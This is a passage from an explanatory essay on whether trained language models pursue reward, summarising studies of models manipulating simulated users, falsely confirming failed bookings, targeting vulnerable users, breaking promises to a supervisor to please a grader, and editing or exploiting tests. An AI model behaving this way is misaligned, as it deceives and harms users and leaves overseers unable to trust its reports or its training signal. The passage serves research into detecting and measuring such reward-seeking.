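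The models acted on the signal, but they didn't have to break anything to do it, because the experimenters had given them control of the reward. The agent's output was its reward, as in Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, and AIXI would have given itself the highest reward as soon as it understood this. The trained models may not have understood it. Their training used REINFORCE, which makes any grade above the recent average more likely, so even a network with no concept of reward would drift towards high grades. The experiment therefore confirms that the incentive leads to high self-grades, but it isn't evidence against Turner.

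### Training on users' approval

A language model needs no special access to influence people, because its ordinary output is text for them to read. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the model, and the researchers trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones.

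In the first of four settings, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. In the second, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed with an error they couldn't see. The other two involved political questions and advice on trying something risky for the first time.

The model was almost entirely well behaved at first but learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. It encouraged violence and drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. In every case it influenced the user rather than tampering with the ratings, which reached the training process exactly as the user gave them. Falsely confirming a booking is like hiding laundry under the bed, because both make an unfinished task look done.

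Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions such as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and it encouraged only them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change.

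The remedies the researchers tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to fix the problem, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

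The model's short horizon, only one or two exchanges, didn't protect the users. Training over as many as ten exchanges didn't increase the harm, because the training was too unstable. When the researchers let the trained model write out private reasoning, it almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user. It rarely expressed an openly harmful motive, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model chooses its answers.

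These results fit Turner's account of training well. The model's answers varied slightly at random, and training strengthened the ones that users liked. The model may have ended up with only a tendency to encourage people who seem dependent, but that does not make the encouragement less harmful to them. Turner's argument gives a robot's owner some protection if the robot has to plan in order to find a way to tamper with its receiver. But a model can learn flattery and concealment even if it does not pursue reward, because they turn up by chance among ordinary answers.

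The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues say an experiment with real users would have been costly and might have been unethical. They point to another study, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces such deception to evaluators who judge the final outcome without checking how the agent reached it.

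Meta has tested training on the reactions of real users, with milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. They trained a network on a million examples to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving the predictions a different weight in each. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts for each version, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a higher weight raised it by 28 per cent. The models' tone became more positive and bubbly, but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

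People often use a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note. When training put too much emphasis on hearts, the model began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers. The hearts came from real people and nobody interfered with the count, so the model raised its score through the person, as Williams's model did. It is less clear whether this was manipulation. Some users may simply have preferred a warmer chatbot, and a count of hearts doesn't distinguish them from users who gave a heart because the model had said goodbye. The model also didn't interact with users during training. It was trained against a network that predicted hearts, and some of what it learned may have worked better on the network than on people.

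### Does the model care what its grader wants?

To find out whether a model pursues reward, researchers have to separate what its grader rewards from what its developers want. While the two agree, past rewards cannot show which one the model pursues, as in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

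They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and training manuals, in which OpenAI's automated grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any AI had behaved. If $R$ is the share of answers that have some feature $f$, the measure is

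$$R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{leadership wants } f)$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The method was also tested on models trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but did poorly with the model trained to please users.

They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reward training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

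| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. Before it read any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did in the 87 per cent condition. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader also grew during training on neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

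The late version deceived the supervisor, but the supervisor had no control over its reward. It did not tamper with its grader or influence it. The experiment measured whether the model's choices depend on what brings reward, which is a step before either tampering or influence. AIXI's choices depend on nothing else, and the late version had moved some way toward that. Because the grader was an automated program, the result doesn't show how a model would treat a human grader whom it could flatter or frighten.

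Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the tests, which is signal tampering. On a matter of coding style unrelated to the tests, the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15. According to Williams and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues had produced reward tampering only in very rare cases, even though its designers had carefully built up to it.

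Other models also show signs of an interest in graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a user asking a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray note suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal patterns for environments that were easier or harder to exploit, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

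This evidence counts against the view that trained models have no interest in reward, but it doesn't show that reward is their final goal. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training a model on fictional documents may also change more than its beliefs. A model might please its grader for the sake of the reward, or to avoid changes to some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up to the study, says the results fit both explanations, but the first is probably closer to the truth for current models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that several goals close to reward are at least about as plausible as reward itself, and carry different risks.

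Whatever the goal is, more training may not remove it. According to the follow-up, a developer cannot reward a model for not trying to get reward. If a developer catches a model like the late version of o3 breaking promises and rewards it for keeping them, the model may learn only that this grader rewards honesty. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the developers want the rewarded behavior, even when it looks like cheating, so that it is never rewarded for defying them. The team expects this to slow the growth of reward-seeking at best.
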